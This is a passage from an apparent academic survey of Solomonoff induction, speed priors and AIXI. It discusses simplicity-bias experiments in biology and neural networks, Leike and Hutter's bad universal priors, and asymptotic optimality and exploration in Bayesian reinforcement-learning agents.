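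One could allow only approximations that agree about which events are impossible. Neth replies that these approximations would then all exclude the same computable sequences from the start. That is a substantive assumption about the world, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

However, the assumption need not be a bad one. Two learners who use speed priors on machines of similar speed both neglect slow sequences, but if a fast program generates the data, both make few errors and so agree most of the time. Under that condition, much of the convergence reply still holds. The dilemma is therefore most damaging to someone who claims to assume only computability.

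Neth also considers a defender who says that her beliefs are the Solomonoff prior and that she uses the approximations only to work out what those beliefs are, as a physicist might use a rounded value of π. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if she could have uncomputable beliefs. He doubts that she can, since any physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. The comparison with π also makes her position look stronger than it is, because a physicist can calculate π to any accuracy she needs and know when she has reached it, whereas nobody can do that for a prediction that is only limit-computable.

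### The gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability, though uncomputable, could still serve as a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems. Philosophers defend ideals of rationality in much the same way. No person has perfectly consistent beliefs, but it may still be good advice to come as close as one can. With algorithmic probability, one would come closer by searching more programs for longer, and with unlimited time the calculation would approach the true prior.

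Sterkenburg's main objection is that any computable method whatever counts as an approximation to some universal prior. Take a predictor $Q$ that always gives a 90% chance that the next bit will differ from the last one. Now define a machine $W$ as follows:

- If the input starts with 0, $W$ treats the rest as random bits and prints a sequence with the probabilities that $Q$ assigns.
- If the input starts with 1, $W$ waits for a million steps and then runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine.

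$W$ is universal, but approximating its prior with fewer than a million steps per program gives exactly $Q$'s predictions, as long as $Q$ runs fast enough. With a larger budget, the approximation starts to include other hypotheses, and it approaches the full prior for $W$ in the limit. So $Q$, like every other computable method, however foolish, is an early stage in approximating a universal prior. Describing a forecaster as "approximating Solomonoff induction" therefore gives no information about how it predicts.

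The obvious reply is to fix the machine beforehand. One can then compare approximations meaningfully, and a larger budget has a definite benefit, because each program added to the calculation brings the usual regret bound relative to that program. But there is no such bound for programs the calculation has not reached, so no finite budget preserves the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

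Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Every computable predictor already favours simplicity under some measure of description length, so telling people to weight hypotheses by simplicity doesn't make the advice more specific. That would require an argument for a particular machine or a particular way of cutting the search short, which Sterkenburg suspects would just be an argument for particular assumptions about the data. He recommends stating those assumptions openly and asking which kinds of data they suit.

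## Evidence on whether the world favours short or fast programs

If every prior contains an assumption about the data, one can try to check that assumption. For the Solomonoff prior, a direct test would be to collect many cases like that of programs A and B and count how often the shorter program is right. It should be right in about 19 cases out of 20 if odds of 16 to 1 are correct, and in about 10 out of 20 if length makes no difference.

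The hard part of counting how often the shorter program is right is choosing which pairs of programs to compare. Infinitely many programs fit any record, so a tester can find as many pairs as she likes in which the longer program is right, and as many in which the shorter one is. If she includes only rivals that a scientist would take seriously, she has already excluded most of the long programs.

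Researchers have measured how often a natural process gives simple outputs when its inputs are random. This is narrower than the question of whether the world favours short or fast programs, but it bears on the argument that something like a random draw of programs produced the world. The random inputs correspond to the coin tosses that pick a program in that argument, and researchers can count the outputs.

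### Random inputs to simple processes

The reason to expect simple outputs is the coding argument that Schmidhuber applied to histories: if a process has a short description, so do its most frequent outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this into an approximate bound that they could test:

$$P(x)\ \lesssim\ 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}.$$

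$P(x)$ is the chance that a random input gives the output $x$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the process but not on $x$. Because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they replaced it with a measure $\tilde K$ based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which reads through a string and counts the distinct patterns in it. They expect the bound to hold if the process is simple and nonlinear, has many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and rarely produces pseudorandom strings.

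They tried it on four systems:

| System | Inputs | Share of outputs that half the inputs lead to | Slope $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding of RNA molecules 55 letters long | 20,000 random sequences | Under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Equations for a biological clock | 1 million random parameter settings | 2% | 0.31 |
| A model of financial trading | 1 million random paths | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Rules for drawing branching plants | Every valid rule of up to 9 symbols | 3% | 0.13 |

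In all four, the frequent outputs were simple. For the biological clock, most of the outputs that came up in sampling had probabilities within a factor of 10 to 100 of the bound.

The bound only limits an output's probability from above, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives a reason why such outputs have little total probability. They come from simple inputs, and most inputs are complex.

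Under the Solomonoff prior, four extra bits divide a program's weight by 16. These experiments cannot confirm or refute that ratio, because they measure Lempel–Ziv complexity rather than program length, and the slope partly reflects how the compressor counts bits. With a slope of 0.32, four extra bits of Lempel–Ziv complexity lower the bound only by a factor of 2.4. Dingle and colleagues estimate the slope as $\log_2$ of the number of possible outputs, divided by the highest complexity of any output. The RNA molecules have about $10^{13}$ possible structures, or 43 bits' worth, so a slope of 0.32 implies a highest complexity of about 135 bits. Yet each structure is a string of only 110 bits, which a program could print verbatim with a little overhead.

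The most informative result is a case in which simple outputs were not favoured. Dingle and colleagues also built an artificial process that multiplies a 32-bit input by a grid of 1,024 random entries, each +1 or −1, and records whether each result is negative. More than half the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these frequent outputs were no simpler than the rest. The grid takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and its details determine which outputs are common. When they built each grid from shifted copies of a single row, the preference for simple outputs appeared only if that row was very simple.

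The preference for simplicity comes from the simplicity of the process, not from random inputs alone, so the random-generation argument needs evidence that the process is simple. RNA folding meets this condition because the same few binding rules apply to molecules of any length. Whether the laws behind all our observations also meet it is a much larger question.

### What evolution has produced

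Living things provide a naturally occurring sample. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, examined 34,287 protein complexes, which are clusters of protein molecules that stick together. They measured a cluster's complexity by the smallest number of different binding surfaces needed to assemble it. The most common clusters needed few different surfaces and were highly symmetric.

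Natural selection might explain this, if symmetric clusters work better. To separate the two explanations, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of flat shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. They rewarded only size, so all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles were equally fit. Only 17 of these have the full fourfold rotational symmetry of a square, yet those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Selection could not have favoured them over other shapes of the same size. Mutations produced them far more often because more genomes encode them.

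RNA molecules of 30 letters can form about 3 million structures, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. Johnston and colleagues generated 32,000 random sequences and compared how often each structure arose with how often it occurred in the database. The correlation was 0.71. For molecules of 100 letters, with the structures grouped into broad shapes, it was 0.92. These correlations support the claim that a structure's frequency in nature reflects how often mutation produces it. They don't measure the link to complexity, but complex structures were also rarer in both the random and natural samples.

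A further test used 60 equations that model how yeast cells divide. Among 5 million random settings of the model's 156 parameters, simple patterns over time were again the most common. The pattern found in real yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent.

*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adds finite state machines and other dynamical systems to the list of systems with this bias, and *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* adds biomorphs, the computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins designed as a simple model of bodily development. According to the biomorph paper, clear evidence from real bodies will probably be harder to get. The long list is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers pick systems that they can simulate and describe briefly, and these are the systems where the theory predicts the bias.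 According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, it is still an open question which systems will show the bias.

### Networks with random parameters

We can't adjust the bias of natural processes. To test whether a bias towards simplicity helps a learner, we would ideally strengthen and weaken that bias and measure the effect. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that weakened it.

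Mingard and colleagues' main network has 10 layers of 40 units, takes 7 bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. Seven bits can take 128 values, so a string of 128 outputs fully describes the function the network computes, and there are $2^{128}$ such strings, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They set the network's parameters at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. These frequencies act as the network's prior. As *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had argued, such a network meets the conditions for the bound. The procedure for turning parameters into a function is short, since it only fills in the numbers and runs the network on every input.

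The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is again a Lempel–Ziv measure. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the total probability was about the same at each level of complexity. The counting argument for odds of 16 to 1 depends on the assumption that these totals are equal, and the measurements show that this is approximately true for this network.

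A slightly weaker bias has a large effect. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions 100 bits more complex would be about 1,000 times more likely as a group, although each one would be less likely. Mingard and colleagues produced a network with a weaker bias by drawing the parameters from a wider range, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network nearly always produced one.

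They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the target was simple. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly when the target was complex.

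The same thing happened with pictures. Weakening the bias made networks worse at recognising handwritten digits and the photographs in a standard collection called CIFAR-10. When the researchers scrambled a quarter or half of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank. (These experiments used a different measure of complexity, based on how densely packed the boundaries between the network's answers are.)

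Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across the sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature. This inference is reasonable but limited. Networks with this bias toward simplicity succeed at labelling photographs, and they would fail if the labels were as complicated as most possible labellings. But people choose which problems to give to networks and publish the successes. People also designed the digits to be easy to tell apart.

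The experiment also doesn't show whether a learner would do better or worse with a penalty steeper than $2^{-K}$, because Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger and could compare $2^{-K}$ only with gentler penalties. Schmidhuber's speed prior $S$ has a steeper penalty, penalising length as $2^{-2\ell}$.

### One compressor among many

Sterkenburg accepts that the network result is interesting and possibly important. He objects when Mingard and colleagues treat the Lempel–Ziv measure as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and look to Solomonoff induction for a deeper explanation. Any probability distribution corresponds to some way of compressing data, so finding that a network's prior matches one popular compressor identifies the network's particular bias without showing that the prior is any closer to *the* universal prior.

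The Solomonoff prior and a weight based on Lempel–Ziv compression can differ greatly, as they do for the first million binary digits of π. A short program prints these digits, so the Solomonoff prior on an ordinary machine gives the string a weight of perhaps $2^{-1000}$ or more. The digits have no repeated patterns that a Lempel–Ziv compressor can use to shorten them much, so the weight based on compressed length is near $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Dingle and colleagues therefore exclude processes that often produce such strings.

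Mingard and colleagues can answer that other complexity measures gave similar results. This strengthens the finding, but all of these measures are computable, and no computable measure covers every computable pattern. Sterkenburg's advice to ask which data suit a learner's bias therefore applies to neural networks too.

His objection rules out deriving a theorem about universal priors from these experiments. It weakens them less as evidence about the world, where a specific measure is an advantage. Suppose that a reference machine $V$ treats one particular random 110-bit string as the simplest, and measures the complexity of every RNA structure by how it differs from that string. On $V$, the structures that occur most often in nature would be complex. The invariance theorem permits $V$, but the RNA data are evidence against using it for RNA. Such evidence helps someone who follows Solomonoff's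 later policy of choosing a machine based on what she knows.

None of these results distinguishes a bias towards short programs from a bias towards fast ones. An ordinary computer can quickly calculate how an RNA molecule folds or run a small network, so the simple outputs in these studies have programs that are both short and fast. Johnston and colleagues raise the case of short but slow programs when they discuss *logical depth*, the time that the shortest program for an output needs to produce it. They leave open how the bias would change for biological processes with greater logical depth.

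### A fast world without chance

Evidence about speed has to come from cases where a short program would be slow or a fast one would leave a trace. Schmidhuber proposes that physicists look for traces in events that seem random. If the speed prior is true, the timing of each neutron decay comes from a short and fast *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a small seed into a long string of random-looking bits. Decays in widely separated places should therefore be related. The same should hold for measurements on entangled particles, whose spins are correlated even when the particles are far apart. Schmidhuber expects the generator to be slightly more than trivial, since too simple a world might contain no observers. He suggests that perhaps nobody has found the pattern because nobody has searched for it systematically.

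This prediction depends on a detail of his prior. Suppose that a 20-bit program copies coin tosses to the output, and that a 100-bit generator with a 128-bit seed produces bits equally fast. For a million bits, each taking one step, the total weights are roughly as follows:

| Prior | True coin tosses | The generator |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior $M$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-100}$ |
| The variant $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-120}$ |
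| Schmidhuber's $S$ | $2^{-1{,}000{,}060}$ | $2^{-348}$ |

Under $M$, each sequence of a million tosses has its own program with a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}020}$, and there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ sequences, so their total weight is $2^{-20}$. $S$ penalises every toss twice, and the number of sequences offsets only one of the penalties. $S_{Kt}$ penalises running time as heavily as $S$ but length only once, and it gives odds of $2^{80}$ to 1 for real chance over the generator, as $M$ does. Someone who favours fast programs can therefore accept that neutrons decay at random. The search for a hidden generator would test the double penalty for length but tell us little about whether running time should count.

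The search would also provide stronger evidence if it succeeded than if it failed. If someone found the generator and it kept predicting decays, that would strongly support $S$ over the other two priors. But a good generator with a 128-bit seed passes every test anyone could feasibly run, so finding no pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Schmidhuber's hope depends on the generator being simple enough to crack.

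He also predicts that the universe will last $2^n$ times longer than it has so far with probability at most $2^{-n}$, if each stretch of history takes about the same amount of computing. For a universe 13.8 billion years old, the chance of reaching a thousand times that age is at most about one in a thousand. Nobody can test this prediction soon. If the $1/t$ rule holds exactly, the chance of the universe ending in the next century is about 1 in 138 million, so surviving the century would hardly count against the rule.

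### What a quantum computer would test

Quantum mechanics may be a real example of a short program that runs slowly. Schmidhuber notes that a simple algorithm could run a discretised version of Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics. On an ordinary computer, the obvious way of doing this becomes infeasible as the system grows, because the full state of $n$ quantum bits consists of $2^n$ numbers, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 quantum bits.

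If the world's computer had to go through every number to make those 300 bits behave exactly as quantum theory says, a penalty of $1/t$ would divide that world's weight by at least $10^{90}$. The Solomonoff prior weights programs by length alone, so it would not reduce the weight at all. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, then, the speed prior gives someone who believes in it a reason to expect that large quantum computers will not work as the theory predicts, provided they measure time on an ordinary computer.

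A working large quantum computer would seem to count against the view that the world favours fast programs, but that view could still be right for either of two reasons. The world might use a faster method that nobody has discovered. For example, if the machine factored a number far beyond the reach of today's ordinary computers, anyone could check the answer by multiplication, but nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly. Or the world's computer might itself be quantum, in which case the calculation would be fast for it.

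The test therefore evaluates the speed penalty together with two other assumptions, that the reference machine is ordinary and that there are no shortcuts. If a large machine failed to work, the result would be just as hard to interpret, since engineering problems such as noise could also be the cause. The best evidence for the speed prior would be a failure that began at a definite amount of computation and had no other physical explanation.

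### What a record of success can support

Even a small direct test could provide substantial evidence. Suppose someone ran one and the shorter program won 17 of 20 fairly chosen contests. An observer who initially gave equal odds to "shorter programs win 16 times in 17" and "they win half the time" should now favour the first by about 76 to 1.

But a third hypothesis fits equally well: shorter programs win 16 times in 17 for the first 20 contests, and lose 16 times in 17 after that. We can discount it only with a prior that gives little weight to arbitrary switches. This is the obstacle Ebtekar and colleagues found in learning from past problems.

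They also suggest that real molecules form simple circuits more easily than complicated ones, so the earliest creatures would already have been biased towards simple functions. Johnston and colleagues' results make this plausible. It could explain how living things became able to learn at all, but the explanation relies on molecules continuing to behave as they have.

Most people assume that frequencies stay steady, and for them the evidence is useful. An observer who makes that assumption can learn from the contests how much to favour a shorter program in the kind of case she sampled. Laplace's rule, applied to 17 wins in 20, gives the shorter program an 82% chance of winning the next contest, or odds of 4.5 to 1. The record of the contests would give her good reason to bet on A at those odds, without any use of the weights $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-14}$.

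## How the prior shapes what an agent does

In those contests, the observer found out every time which program was right, whichever she had bet on. An agent is often worse off, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes an action is bad, it won't try that action, so no observation will correct the belief.

Suppose programs A and B describe two environments in which a left lever gives a reward of 0.3 per step. Under B, a right lever gives 0.9 per step. Under A, pulling the right lever even once permanently ends all rewards. The two programs make the same predictions as long as the agent pulls only the left lever, so what it observes doesn't change their prior odds. If the prior favors A by 16 to 1, the agent expects 0.9/17, or about 0.05 per step, from the right lever, so it pulls the left one for the rest of its life. If the prior odds are even, it expects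 0.45 from the right lever and pulls it immediately.

If B is true, the first agent gives up 0.6 units on every step, or 600,000 in a million steps. A predictor that started with the same 16 to 1 odds would lose at most about three more bits in total than one that started with even odds. This problem did not arise in the earlier two-lever example, because pulling either lever revealed which program was right.

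Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad prior, produced by the choice of reference machine, can make AIXI behave in almost any way. AIXI's forecasts of the reward from its own policy converge to the truth, but it may never learn what other policies would have earned. So although changing the reference machine has only a bounded effect on a predictor's loss, its effect on AIXI's reward has no such bound.

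### The indifference prior

Their first bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. Suppose that the agent lives for $m$ cycles and that each action is a 0 or a 1. Take an ordinary universal machine $U$ that runs environment programs, and build a new machine $U'$ that reads $m$ extra bits, $s$, before the program $p$:

$$U'(sp,\,a)=U(p,\,a\oplus s).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that $U'$ flips the agent's $k$th action if the $k$th bit of $s$ is 1, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. $U'$ then passes the result to $U$.

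In the coin-tossing experiment, coin tosses choose the bits of $s$. Whatever the agent does, half the weight goes to programs that swap its next action for the other one. If one lever gives a reward of 0.3 and the other gives 0.9, the agent expects 0.6 from either. Learning whether the machine swapped the first action doesn't help the agent predict what will happen to the second, because a separate coin toss decides each swap. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

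This prior is universal, since $U'$ can run every program that $U$ can. But Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural, because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and has to be built for one particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles, the proof no longer applies. Such a machine is also a problem for predictors, because when the shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, the usual error bound allows a predictor to get all of the first $m$ bits wrong.

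### The dogmatic prior

Their second construction works for any lifetime. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever", and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ over environments. Then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it pays nothing forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior is

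$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It is still universal because every environment in $\xi$ keeps a positive weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything it sees. Their weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, however much data arrives. If the agent deviates, only the second part can pay anything. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the agent expects no more than

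$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ <\ \varepsilon.$$

It will therefore stick to $\pi$ as long as the ordinary mixture expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that $\pi$ earns 0.3 per step, that deviating would really earn 0.9, and that the prior assigns probability 0.001 to the true environment and 0.999 to hell. The agent expects deviating to earn only $0.001\times 0.9=0.0009$ per step, far less than the 0.3 it already earns, so it never deviates. After 1,000 steps it has earned 300 units instead of 900, and its probability for the true environment is still 0.001. It would deviate only if that probability were above 1/3.

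The dogmatic prior is an excellent predictor. On histories that follow $\pi$, it makes the same forecasts as the ordinary mixture. On other histories, its total log loss exceeds the ordinary mixture's by at most $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$, or about 11 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001.

The threat works because hell is permanent. Suppose instead that after a bad result the agent loses only that step's reward and can then go back to the left lever. With $N$ steps left, trying the right lever once changes its expected total reward by about $0.0006N-0.3$. An agent with more than 500 steps left would try it, even though it is 99.9% sure it will get nothing. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which Bayesian agents do learn to act optimally. In that class, as in this example, the agent can always recover from a mistake and looks further and further ahead.

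A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even on simple tasks. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. With a prior that dogmatically favours a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. More generally, for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy would earn in every environment.

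### Scores that depend on the machine

One could hope to rule out such agents with an objective measure of how well an agent does. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its average reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the *discounted* reward that $\pi$ can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite. AIXI has the highest possible score, provided the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

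If the two priors differ, the score can be almost anything:

| Held fixed | Chosen freely | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum |
| AIXI | The measure's prior | AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, while others score at least $1-\varepsilon$ |
| Any computable policy | The measure's prior | The policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum |

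For the first row, Leike and Hutter make AIXI dogmatic about a very bad policy. The policy must be computable, but it can read the worst possible actions for a long initial period from a stored table. After that it can do anything, because discounting makes the later rewards almost irrelevant.

The environment in the second row is defined from AIXI's first action. It pays nothing forever after that action and the full reward forever after any other, and it has a weight of $1-\varepsilon$. The third row again uses a dogmatic prior, and the policy can even be "do nothing".

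*Pareto optimality* does not weight environments, and as a result it cannot distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too. For example, one computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the first action is left and 0 forever if it is right, and another does the reverse. The policy "always left" does better in the first environment, and "always right" does better in the second. The same argument applies to any two policies that differ, because for each policy there is an environment that rewards the action it takes where they first differ.

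### What action requires of a prior

The argument that any universal prior will do depends on dominance, which the dogmatic prior also has. Justifying an agent's prior also requires defending the relative weights it gives to environments that look the same under the agent's current policy, or showing that the agent will explore enough to tell them apart.

If the prior tracked the truth, so that environments occurred as often as their weights imply, that would be enough to justify it. AIXI maximises average reward under those weights, so no other policy would earn more on average. The arguments that simplicity helps inquiry give the prior less support. Kelly's inquirer eventually receives the evidence whichever theory she names, but an agent that never pulls the right lever never receives the evidence about it. The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues compares forecasters on the same data, but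 a rival agent would have acted differently and seen different data.

Another possibility, which Leike and Hutter consider, is to require that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can each run the other's programs when a short translator is put in front of them. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since $U'$ needs $m$ extra bits to run an ordinary program, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles. But a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.001$ needs only about 10 extra bits. The translator that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs has to describe the policy $\pi$, but it can still be short if the policy is as simple as "always pull left". A limit strict enough to exclude this dogmatic machine would also exclude most harmless machines. Leike and Hutter also point out that the requirement doesn't specify which machine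 counts as ordinary.

A penalty on running time doesn't exclude dogmatic priors either. Consider a machine that treats its tape as follows:

- If the first bit is 0, it runs the rest as an ordinary environment program, but checks every action against $\pi$ and pays nothing forever after the first deviation.
- If the tape starts with 1 and then ten 0s, it runs the rest as an ordinary environment program without checking.

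Each environment program of $\ell$ bits now has a version with hell, of $\ell+1$ bits, and a version without, of $\ell+11$ bits. Checking whether the agent pulled the left lever takes very little time. Even if it doubled the running time, the odds in favour of hell would be large:

| Weight of a program | Odds for the version with hell |
|---|---|
| $2^{-\ell}$ | 1,024 to 1 |
| $2^{-\ell}/t$ | 512 to 1 |
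| $2^{-2\ell}/t$ | 524,288 to 1 |

At odds of 512 to 1 in favour of hell, the agent expects a reward of less than 0.002 per step from a lever that actually gives 0.9. Penalising length twice, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does, makes this dogmatic belief much stronger. Hell is also very quick to compute because the program only has to print zeros, while the version without hell has to keep computing a world. A speed penalty can therefore strengthen the agent's expectation that deviating leads to hell.

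Penalizing running time weakens dogmas about policies that are slow to compute. Suppose checking the $n$th action takes $2^n$ steps, while the version without hell needs one step per cycle. Under the weights $2^{-\ell}/t$, the version without hell is favored by about 100 to 1 after 20 cycles, even though the agent has obeyed $\pi$ throughout. But many harmful policies, including doing nothing, are quick to compute.

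On a machine that wasn't designed to favour hell, adding hell to an environment program takes extra code. If it takes 50 bits, the version with hell has about $2^{-50}$ times the weight of the original and hardly affects the agent. This is a good reason to prefer such a machine, but it is a judgement about which environments are plausible and doesn't follow from dominance.

### Agents that keep exploring

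In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment. The key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so choosing better weights cannot completely remove the problem.

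Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two standards for an agent in the long run. Let $V^*_t$ be the most that any policy could earn from step $t$ onwards, given what has already happened, and let $V^\pi_t$ be what the agent's policy earns. A *strongly asymptotically optimal* agent satisfies

$$V^*_t-V^\pi_t\ \to\ 0$$

in every environment of the class. For a *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent, only the average of these gaps over time has to go to zero. It can make serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a shrinking share of its time.

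No deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, at least when the discount function is computable. The proof starts with an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. An agent that comes to act optimally there must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". The proof then constructs a second environment that looks the same to this agent, but where a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 on every later "down". The agent never plays a run that long, so its reward never exceeds 1/2 on any step.

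An agent can meet the weak standard with ordinary geometric discounting, where each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before it. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all computable deterministic environments and usually acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts a burst of about $\ln k$ random actions. In a million steps it starts about 14 bursts and spends roughly 100 steps exploring. The share of time spent exploring goes to zero, but the bursts get longer, so they eventually cover any stretch of time the agent cares about.

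The list can be in any order, so exploration restores something like the claim that any universal weighting will do, but only in the long run, which can be very long. If a better reward requires ten particular actions in a row, and only a burst of exploration would ever produce them, the agent has about a 1% chance of finding it in its first million steps. No computable deterministic agent meets even the weak standard, by an argument like the one that shows AIXI is uncomputable. Whether any agent can meet it also depends on the discount function. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, exploring far enough ahead would take up a fixed share of its life, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent meets the standard for one such discount function.

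Lattimore later designed BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with phases in which it seeks as much information as possible. It meets the weak standard in random environments as well, if its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a simpler method, Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts as though that environment were the true one. It draws again after one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that carry nearly all the weight it currently gives to future reward.

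In the dogmatic example, each draw has a 0.001 chance of picking the environment in which the right lever gives a reward of 0.9. The agent usually draws hell and keeps pulling the left lever, but on average it first tries the right lever on the thousandth draw. If each draw lasts for an effective horizon of 20 steps, this takes about 20,000 steps, and the agent collects about 12,000 units less reward than if it had switched at once. After that, it knows which environment it is in and receives 0.9 per step.

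*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains why this works in general by distinguishing three groups of environments that the agent might draw. For some, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give, which the agent discovers by acting on them. The rest predict too little reward, and the agent gets evidence against them when it draws an environment from the first group and earns more than they predicted.

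Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap $V^*_t-V^\pi_t$ goes to zero under Thompson sampling. The agent can still make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the probability of making one at a given time shrinks to zero. They also show that Thompson sampling fails the strong standard, using a counterexample in which every environment that makes a certain exploratory action optimal also makes repeating it optimal. The agent therefore wastes a second step each time it explores, which it does infinitely often.

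Earlier work left open whether an agent that randomises could be strongly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that is, if its horizon has a fixed limit. Randomising lets an agent keep exploring forever while the chance that it explores in the near future shrinks to zero. Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, though it would be for many smaller classes.

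Exploration can waste a lot of reward when the prior is good. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the first lever always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ other levers gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 1,000 other levers, 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a Bayesian agent that stays with the first lever loses about one unit of reward in total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 units to gain 0.001 per step afterwards.

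### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose the dogmatic prior is correct, and in 999 out of 1,000 cases like this one the right lever ends all payments. An agent using Thompson sampling will eventually pull it in every case. The agent earns 0.3 per step until then, and afterwards earns 0.9 in one case and nothing in the other 999, an average of 0.0009. AIXI keeps earning 0.3. Thompson sampling therefore helps the agent if the dogma is false but loses it nearly all its reward if the dogma is true, and the data from the left lever are the same in both cases.

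The definitions of asymptotic optimality leave out this loss, because they compare the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its present position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that an agent in a trap is acting optimally, since every other policy would do just as badly from there. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent can meet such a standard only by trying every trap, since any one of them could conceal a large reward. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

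An agent's *regret* is the difference between the reward it earns and what the best policy would have earned from the first step, so it includes reward lost to traps. With traps, regret can grow in proportion to time, and no method can prevent this in every environment. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero if the environment is *recoverable* and the discount function is well behaved. An environment is recoverable if an agent can follow any policy up to step $t$, then switch to the best one, and get nearly the same value from that point on as if it had followed the best policy all along, with the gap vanishing as $t$ grows.

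Recoverability is a strong assumption. With geometric discounting, the agent always looks the same distance ahead, so recovery has to get faster and faster as time passes. If the horizon grows instead, the agent has more time to repair mistakes, and many ordinary environments qualify. But someone still has to know that the environment is recoverable before letting the agent explore freely, and a universal prior was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

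### When a hypothesis stops predicting

When programs in AIXI's prior stop producing percepts, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than one. The agent's choices can then depend on how much reward it expects if percepts stop.

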